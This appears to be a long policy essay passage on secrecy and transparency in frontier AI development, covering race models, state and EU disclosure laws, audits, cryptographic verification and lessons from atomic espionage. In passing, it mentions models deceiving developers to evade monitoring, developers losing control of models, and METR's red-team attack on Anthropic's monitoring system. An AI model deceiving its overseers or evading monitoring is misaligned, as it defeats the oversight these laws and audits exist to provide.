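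A little experimental evidence suggests that people's position in a race affects the risks they take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development, and their general attitude to risk explained little of their choices. They were less reckless when they faced a high risk themselves. We cannot infer from an idealised game how a government or a company board would behave, but the result suggests that a cautious person may take risks after falling behind.

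### How decisive a small lead is

In the 2013 model, even the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If k1 and k2 are two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with this probability:

exp(m·k1) / (exp(m·k1) + exp(m·k2))

The number m measures decisiveness, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state whose performance is 0.2 ahead wins about 55 per cent of the time when m is 1 and about 88 per cent when m is 10. A state therefore gains much more from cutting corners when m is 10 than when it is 1.

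When decisiveness and enmity are both high, public information about capabilities can be more dangerous than private information. This was the case for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. As decisiveness falls, public information becomes the safer option. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, this happens when m drops below about 6.

The paper associates low decisiveness with the early stages of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness with the final stages. If so, the argument for hiding capabilities grows stronger as developers approach their goal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect governments to see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. They wrote when experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that unfounded hype could make states take more risks. Governments that shared Kokotajlo's expectation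 of fully automated AI research around the end of 2028 would probably treat the race as highly decisive.

Another of their results weakens the case for relying on a careful leader. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. An AI company in second place may run dangerous experiments long before anyone has won, and the leader's spare time doesn't make those experiments safer.

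### Whether the leader knows it is ahead

Secrecy can also keep a leader from knowing that it has time to spare, as the commenter on GAA's essay objected. The objection is weaker in the private-information case, because a strong team can infer that it is probably ahead. But team A still took a 25 per cent risk against a rival so weak that A could have avoided the risk entirely.

A government can also guess wrongly about a rival's strength. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous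 race.

The dates make this less convincing. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. Earlier decisions may explain some of these missiles, but better information didn't end the build-up. Rivals may also interpret the same facts differently. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of a precaution that seems reasonable to one side and aggressive to the other.

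GAA replied to the commenter that developers could reveal their capabilities and keep their techniques secret. In the 2013 model, this would preserve the leader's margin and let the leader see it, which is the best arrangement when the margin is wide. But when team B is close behind, the same disclosure raises the risk from 25 to 70 per cent. A legislature has to write the rule before it knows how wide the margin will be.

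A regulator could try to solve this by collecting the figures in confidence and announcing only wide gaps. But companies would soon realise that the regulator's silence meant a close race. GAA's distinction therefore answers the objection when one company is clearly ahead, but it gives no general reason to publish capabilities.

### The openness Bostrom favours

Bostrom wrote his paper when the leading companies still published much of their work. He treats openness as a set of separate choices and worries most about developers promptly publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas near the end of the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data. Publishing the same ideas many years earlier would do less harm, since they would probably have spread by the final stage anyway.

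A developer might therefore publish freely at first and stop later. Bostrom points out that this would sacrifice one of the main benefits of openness. A developer that can stop whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share what it eventually builds.

He also doubts that openness would make AI safer by giving many developers similar systems. Those developers might keep one another in check, but if they had all copied the same published design, their systems might share the same flaw. He accepts that openness would make it harder for one group to monopolise the benefits of AI. But if computing power were plentiful and only one idea were missing, publishing everything else could let a very small group find that idea and win.

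The partial openness he favours covers safety methods, goals, plans and how a project is governed. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they soon notice when a system doesn't work. Outsiders may correct this bias, and they may also care more about the public's safety than about the developer's success.

Openness about goals could reduce enmity between developers, and in the race model, lower enmity always reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. A company that expects to benefit from its rival's success has less reason to cut corners, so Bostrom suggests that developers might own shares in one another or set up joint research ventures. He is undecided about openness about capabilities, because it would help governments and the public prepare but might also intensify the race.

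Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that a partial improvement in safety can lead states to deploy a dangerous technology they would otherwise have left alone, and the extra use may cancel or even outweigh the improvement. This is less of a problem when competitors are already using their riskiest technology. Leading AI companies already use their most capable models internally, so sharing safety methods would probably still help.

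### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories discover the same dangerous method, and each decides alone whether to publish it. If each has a one in ten chance of wrongly judging publication safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish. The others cannot reverse that decision, so the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

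A laboratory that wants to publish a risky result should therefore ask why others with the same result have not published it. But this is mainly a reason to consult them, and it doesn't justify a general policy of secrecy. The 65 per cent figure is also too high if laboratories tend to make the same mistakes.

The unilateralist's curse is a weaker objection to a law requiring publication than to a single company's choice to publish, because a law is a collective decision. But one country's law would release the information to every country, and others might disagree with that decision. A law without exceptions would also prevent developers from withholding the rare result that everyone considers dangerous, which is a good argument for including an exception.

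### Slowing research by limiting what spreads

Some people want to restrict the spread of research in order to slow AI progress, whoever is in the lead. The critic of *AI 2040* who proposed a ban on sharing discoveries feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large datacenters would then achieve little, because far too many people could use the algorithm.

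The critic suggested that only researchers with security clearances should have access to advanced AI knowledge, and that they should face criminal penalties for passing it on. American restrictions on military radar and nuclear weapons research show that a government can maintain such rules for decades. Applying them to AI would slow research drastically, which the critic considered most of their benefit.

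Under this arrangement, Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The companies would have to hide their methods from the public but reveal them to both governments, which is quite different from letting companies keep their own secrets.

Kokotajlo was open to a stricter plan if enough political support appeared and someone found a way to limit the harm to public debate. Plan A relies instead on banning unsafe research and steering companies towards progress that needs a lot of computing power.

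Another participant defended Plan A by estimating that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If so, a small group would gain little from reading the published research. The participant gave no evidence for the estimate. Even if it is accurate, the single breakthrough that worried the critic could come from the remaining 10 per cent.

The stricter plan also has a weakness. If both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, either could run it without the other finding out. When a participant raised this problem, the critic replied that keeping the algorithm between two governments would be better than releasing it, but still estimated a 95 per cent chance of human extinction within three years. The critic's case for restriction depends on using the delay before such a discovery to find a better solution.

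Legally required publication also has an uncertain effect on the pace of research. Bostrom thought it could speed research up or slow it down, because companies might invest less in ideas they could not keep to themselves. The argument for secrecy as a way to slow the spread of ideas is strongest for methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI, and much weaker for test results, incident reports and most safety research.

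### The lead over China

The argument about leads can apply to countries as well as companies. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the AI race between the United States and China will intensify. If only the United States required its companies to publish their methods, Chinese developers could use them without having to publish their own. Publishing more efficient ways of using chips could also partly offset the restrictions that the United States has placed on China's access to advanced chips since 2022.

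Supporters of an American lead also think it matters which country wins. In one version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies are more anxious than autocracies to avoid a disaster. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when its rival is an autocracy than when it is another democracy. But they base the assumption on how democracies treat casualties in war, and it may not hold for AI.

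The race model complicates this argument, because a government that fears its rival more gets less safety from the same lead. The leader can choose complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as its enmity. An American government that considered Chinese success as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1) would therefore need twice the lead of one whose enmity was 0.5.

A lead may also be worth less than it appears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares a complete pause with a race that carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to choose a moratorium. The result depends heavily on the size of the danger from an uncontrolled superintelligence, which in the model can outweigh the advantage of winning.

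The national-security argument is a strong objection to an American law that would publish valuable methods while China kept its own methods secret. But it is a poor reason to withhold information from American officials, because a government that wants to protect a lead needs to know how large the lead is and whether the company that holds it is using any of it to work on safety.

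## The case for limited disclosure with outside checks

Several governments have begun to write a middle position into law. The public learns what a company's models can do, what dangers the company has found and how it handles them. Officials or outside assessors see more, in confidence, and the methods for building the models stay secret. This is close to what GAA suggested, except that someone other than the developer checks the claims.

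### Four measures from two opponents

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and the policy analyst Dean Ball published a joint proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a few weeks earlier, but they found that they agreed about secrecy. They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or legislators could require:

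- **New capabilities.** A company would announce when it first saw a model in development reach a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. It would not explain how the model got there. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- **Training goals.** A company would publish the principles it trains its models to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI already did this in some form.
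- **Safety cases.** A company would publish its argument that a model will behave as intended, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the argument.
- **Whistleblowers.** The law would protect employees who reported violations or extreme risks, along the lines of the final version of SB 1047.

Kokotajlo and Ball argued that without knowing what companies were building, the public could not sensibly debate AI policy and might support ill-informed laws, or no law when one was needed. They also feared that a company could build a system that could change the world while only its own staff and a few senior officials knew about it.

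The second measure also has a practical use. If a chatbot keeps steering people away from a topic, a user who can read its principles can tell whether the company intended this or made a mistake.

The first measure is the most ambitious, and anonymity would protect the company less than it seems to. If five companies are close to the frontier, the other four would learn from the announcement that a rival has succeeded. In the race model of Armstrong et al., such news can make a close race more dangerous. But competitors would normally learn of the capability when the company released the model, so the measure mainly gives them and the public earlier notice.

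*AI 2040*, from Kokotajlo's group, proposes that developers publish nearly all their research. This conflicts less than it seems to with his earlier proposal with Ball, because *AI 2040* assumes a treaty that slows AI development, whereas he and Ball were writing for companies that were still racing.

### Trust, but verify

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended that the state "trust, but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan had used about arms control. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow this advice. He announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands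 AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

The reasoning starts from an "evidence dilemma", described by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on carrying out the law. Legislators who write detailed rules now may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. Companies also have much of the expertise needed to write the rules. California therefore lets each company design its own safety practices, but requires it to publish and follow them. Officials can check the company's claims and use what they learn to write better rules later.

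SB 53 depends more on trust than on verification. A company must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. The state can instead rely on a ban on misleading statements, reports of serious incidents, confidential summaries of some risk assessments, and employees who are willing to speak up.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions in *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy), the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in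 the previous year.

The laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

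The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in another way.

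| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Strictest duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
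| Public information | Safety framework; report on each new model at release | Same | Same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Information for officials only | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, the fuller framework and model reports |
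| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Same | Same | Under the Code, commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken safeguards |
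| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle critical safety risks; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No section on this | Same as California | The EU whistleblower directive covers breaches of the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
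| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

In the three states, the safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The law requires the company to follow its framework and review it every year. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and give a reason.

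The report on each model includes summaries of the company's risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. But the company has to publish it only when it makes the model available to others. A company could use a model for its own research for a year without telling the public anything specific about it, although officials should receive summaries of the company's assessments of the risk.

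Officials do not hear about every serious security failure either. All three state laws treat the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so they would not require a company to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its model if nobody was hurt. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

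A developer that trains a model above the threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic report and tell officials about incidents. But the main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state has little power under these acts to punish a smaller one that doesn't comply.

New York amended its law before it took effect, bringing it close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The amendment also lowered New York's maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier version of the bill would have required third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports, but the final act does not.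 The amendment created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation. California's officials have no comparable power under SB 53.

The European rules give officials the most access. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation and evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. The fines are also much larger. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined €600 million in Europe, whereas California's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. But companies have to publish less under the Code than under the American laws. They send full reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where these are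 needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

None of these laws fully adopts what Kokotajlo and Ball proposed. California and Illinois protect some whistleblowers, and the published frameworks and risk summaries serve part of the purpose of a safety case. But no state requires a company to publish the principles it trains its models to follow, or to tell the public about a dangerous capability before release.

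### Who checks the companies' claims

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift away from relying on developers' own reports. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract with technical experts in frontier model safety.

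The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

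The state government sees less than the auditor. The company sends officials the redacted report, and when they ask to see the auditor's report, the same redactions may apply. If the auditor overlooks something in the redacted material, the attorney general may have no easy way to notice.

The audit is also narrower than the phrase "AI safety audit" suggests. If a company's framework sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, and the company follows the framework, the auditor can truthfully report that it complied. An auditor who thinks the threshold is absurd could say so when recommending improvements, but the act does not clearly require the company to change it.

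California has begun regulating auditors before requiring audits. A law-firm summary on Mondaq describes two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law to register from January 1, 2029. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks.

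A company doesn't have to hire either kind, but SB 813 gives it an incentive to. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the court may treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It is unclear how much protection this gives, and it may remain unclear until a court rules on it.

The rule about former employees could matter a lot, because few people understand these systems well and those who do often change employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and another member of the writing group has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Ball, who advised the group, is now at OpenAI. Auditors will have to recruit from the same small pool of people, probably at lower salaries.

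An annual audit can also come too late. The company may have finished a risky training run months before an auditor reads about it, and may already have used the model to build the next one. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its models and staff, could raise a concern the week it arises.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The value of these voluntary promises depends on their terms. An evaluator is not much more independent than an employee if the company chooses, pays and can dismiss them, and they need its permission to speak. Earlier in 2026, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and showed that outsiders can find real weaknesses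 from the inside, but that was a single project with an agreed target.

Six days after Amodei's essay, Newsom took up the same idea in an executive order. He gave state officials until November 16, 2026, to advise him, with help from national experts, on whether verification organisations could work onsite at frontier developers. He also asked whether these organisations should check the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether incident reporting should cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model. If California made onsite verification a legal duty, a company could no longer remove evaluators because their work had become inconvenient.

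### Checking a secret without publishing it

An auditor can confirm a claim about secret material without publishing it. The simplest way is controlled access, as in Illinois, where the auditor reads the records on the company's premises and leaves with a signed conclusion. The public must then trust the auditor, who must trust that the company hasn't altered its records before the visit. Cryptography can help guard against such changes.

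Take one of the facts that Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose, the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Suppose a company made 10,000 changes last quarter and claims that an expert reviewed all of them. It can't publish the changes, because they contain its algorithmic secrets. It could instead do the following:

1. For every change, the company writes a log entry containing the code, the date and the reviewer's name, and adds a random string of characters.
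2. It runs each entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Altering one character of the entry would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the entry from the fingerprint alone.
3. It gives the auditor all 10,000 fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, they come to only 320 kilobytes.
4. The auditor picks 100 of them at random.
5. The company shows the auditor those 100 entries in its own office. The auditor recalculates their fingerprints to make sure that they match, and asks the reviewers about their work.

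The company has to hand over the fingerprints before it knows which entries the auditor will choose, so it cannot repair those entries afterwards. If 5 per cent of the changes had no review, a sample of 100 would miss them all with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If only 1 per cent had no review, the same sample would miss them all 37 per cent of the time, and the auditor would need a sample of about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

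The method shows that the company hasn't changed its log since handing over the fingerprints, but not that the log was accurate to begin with. A company could leave a change out, or a reviewer could approve changes without reading them. The interviews may expose a careless reviewer, but to find a missing change, the auditor would need another record to compare with the log, such as the datacenter's own record of what ran on its machines.

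A zero-knowledge proof could keep the material secret even from the auditor. This cryptographic method proves that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a company could prove that a model with a particular fingerprint achieved a particular score on a safety test without showing the weights to anyone outside the company.

Such proofs take a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a run, a test of 10,000 questions would take about 104 days on one machine. Newer methods may be much faster, but frontier models are much larger, so controlled access is probably still the more practical choice in 2026. Some chips can sign a statement of which program they ran, which takes far less computing, but everyone then has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody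 has tampered with the chip.

Even a perfect cryptographic proof would establish only the test score. Someone would still have to judge whether the test was any good, and whether the company was using a more dangerous model it had not tested. An assessor with broad access can ask about both, so cryptography is more useful for helping auditors than for replacing them.

### Does this reveal enough to judge the risk?

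Critics who want more openness argue that these laws produce documents that don't show how dangerous a model is. SB 53 gives this argument some support. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Two companies could therefore use different tests and thresholds, and a reader would struggle to tell which model was safer.

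Redactions make this harder, because companies can publish redacted documents without an outsider's approval. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. The public also learns little about incidents, since incident reports are exempt from public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report from 2027, but with anonymised and combined figures.

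Defenders reply that the disclosures are meant as a beginning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues think SB 53 should not be California's last law on the subject. They accept that the state must do more to build up independent evaluation and to make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents, and they want it to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

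A better reply is that these acts give a published promise legal force. Before SB 53, a company could announce a safety policy and then ignore it. Now the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially misleading statement about it. An outsider who notices that the company's conduct contradicts its framework can complain of a specific breach.

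That answers the charge that the documents are worthless, but they may still be too thin. A legal duty to keep a vague promise is still vague, and the penalty is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. States could fix much of this without requiring total research transparency, or even the publication of any technique. They could specify a few tests that every company must run and report in the same way, require companies to report the theft of model weights even if no one is hurt, and let officials read the auditor's full report.

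### Does it cost too much?

The opposite criticism is that companies must spend time and money on paperwork that makes nobody safer. Much of this complaint is about the number of different laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) similarly contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days. A developer must also file ownership statements in both New York and Illinois and pay a share of each state's cost of running its law.

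This objection is weak when applied to the published documents. The states copied most of their definitions and requirements from one another, so a company can write one framework and follow the shortest deadline in every state. The laws also accept a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model, if it contains the required information. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. All three states also let a company satisfy their incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if officials designate one.

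Audits are more expensive, and critics have a better case against them. An auditor who checks only that a company has followed its own procedures could use up the time of scarce safety experts without learning much about the model. If several states required separate audits, the same experts might have to answer the same questions repeatedly. SB 813 is meant to limit this duplication by requiring California's officials to accept earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements.

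The cost of an audit is easier to justify when the auditor can test the model and the company's safeguards as well as read its procedures. Illinois's act allows access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for judging compliance, but the wording does not clearly cover attacking a monitoring system, as METR did. The state should settle that question before the first audits begin in 2028.

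## Would a ban on secrecy end espionage?

The disclosure laws now in force give spies little reason to stop, because companies may still keep their weights, their methods and most of their training data secret. The commenter who said that there would be no espionage without secrets had a far wider ban in mind. Total research transparency comes closest to such a ban, and it would make stealing methods pointless, since anyone could download them. But it would leave other things secret, and foreign governments would still want to know whether the published record was complete.

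### What would still be worth stealing

Most proposals, including total research transparency, keep model weights secret. Publishing the weights would remove the reason to steal them, but it would also give the finished model to criminals and covert projects. A thief who copies the weights can skip training entirely. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and the run for Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. A country short of chips might be able to run a stolen model long before it could train its own, even with full instructions. Publishing the instructions therefore does little to deter theft of the weights.

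RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
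| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The AI Futures Project wants weights to be secure against such states under any version of Plan A. It considers the same level of protection for algorithms "incredibly difficult", which is partly why it would rather publish them. AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario, predicts that spies will steal both weights and algorithms.

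The commenter's argument works best for algorithms. If developers had to publish their code and experiments as they worked, a spy who memorised a new training method would gain nothing that wasn't already public. A few training settings would stay secret, along with whatever researchers know but haven't written down.

Spies would still target training data, because total research transparency leaves a significant part of it secret. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of the improvement in newer models comes from the billions of dollars companies spend on data. Companies pay doctors and scientists to write questions and model answers, and build detailed copies of popular websites where AI agents can practise. If everyone had the same algorithms, this data would account for more of the difference between companies, so rivals would have more reason to steal it.

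No serious proposal would publish customers' conversations with a model, which may include a company's source code, a patient's symptoms or a diplomat's draft. Spies already want this kind of information from other technology companies. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, mention Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to read sensitive data on cloud servers. The best protection is to delete the conversations, as Plan A would allow for some lower-risk uses.

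Military uses would also stay secret. A foreign army might know exactly how an American company trained a model and still not know which weapons use it or how far commanders trust its advice. Publishing the research could make these secrets more valuable, because an enemy who knew the model's weaknesses would want to know where to exploit them.

Intentions are the hardest espionage target to remove, since a government can publish its research without revealing what it would do in a crisis. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI development closely and to have advanced espionage capabilities. Chinese leaders would want to know whether the United States planned to keep an agreement, how it would respond to a violation and whether it would use a large lead in AI for military ends. Only a few people may know the answers, or they may not have decided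 yet.

### Spying to check the disclosures

A ban on secrecy also creates a new reason to spy, because each government has to find out whether the other is obeying it. *Introducing Plan A* says that under the plan, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at sites its auditors could inspect. American intelligence agencies would have to look for the rest.

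That remainder could be large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that China had between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled chips by the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median was roughly a third of China's total computing power, so the total was about 2 million H100 equivalents. 1.5 per cent of that would be 30,000 chips, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four days. A frontier model would take much longer, but both countries would also have far more chips by the time Plan A began.

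*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and how to detect them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without another country's cooperation. These methods would be useful with or without a treaty.

Better AI may also make published records harder to trust. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap and disinformation widespread, and concludes that human sources will become more important. If a company can generate convincing false training logs, a foreign government may want to ask an employee whether the published logs are real.

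Spying to verify compliance can make an agreement safer, because a government that can check for itself has less reason to assume the other side is cheating. But an agent who can tell whether a secret datacenter exists may also be able to steal the model inside it, and a country that catches the agent will probably assume theft was the goal.

### What the Smyth Report left for spies

The early history of the atomic bomb shows how publication and spying can work together. The United States released the Smyth Report on August 11, 1945, five days after it bombed Hiroshima. Officials thought citizens of a democracy ought to know about the weapon, and expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the report's contents anyway. They also wanted a clear boundary between what people could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Journalists were already looking into the project, and tens of thousands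 of former employees might talk to them.

The report explained the general physics, the scale of the project and the main methods of separating isotopes. It did not describe implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium. The amount of material needed to sustain an explosive chain reaction falls with the square of its density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. The simpler Hiroshima bomb used a gun to fire one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a mass large enough to sustain the reaction.

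General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that advanced technical details like these were the secrets that mattered. His critics thought that even a general outline would save Soviet engineers a lot of time. The historian Michael Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong". Soviet managers used the report to train thousands of engineers who had never worked on anything nuclear.

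Spies supplied much of what the report left out. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists on the project, separately gave the Soviet Union the implosion design, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first bomb. Other agents provided plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, data from a Canadian reactor, part of a bomb's triggering mechanism and 162 micrograms of uranium-235. In all, the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, although they made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees.

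The stolen plutonium bomb design was particularly useful because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The theft therefore weakened the Western attempt to control the supply of ore.

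An account published by the Nuclear Museum says that for a couple of years most of what Moscow knew about the Manhattan Project came from Britain, because Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged their countries' programmes. Limited sharing of AI secrets carries the same danger, since every auditor or partner who receives one becomes another target for spies.

### Why stolen information was harder to use

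Soviet leaders did not always believe their spies. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian describes how a British report that reached Moscow in October 1941 showed that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap and the German army was advancing on the capital. The implosion design was more convincing because it came from two spies. Having a second source mattered to the scientists, who had reason to fear execution if their first test failed.

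Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, also had to hide the source of his information from his colleagues. Carnegie Corporation (1995), drawing on Holloway's book about the Soviet bomb, recounts that he presented stolen findings as suggestions in meetings and seminars, and the others then investigated them independently. But any engineer could study the Smyth Report openly. Published information can therefore be more useful to a rival than stolen information, so openness still has a downside even if the rival's spies are very good.

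Secrecy can also give information away. According to a review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov drew his conclusions from the sudden disappearance of articles on nuclear topics from American publications. A company that published nearly everything would have the same problem, because anything it withheld would show rivals where to look.

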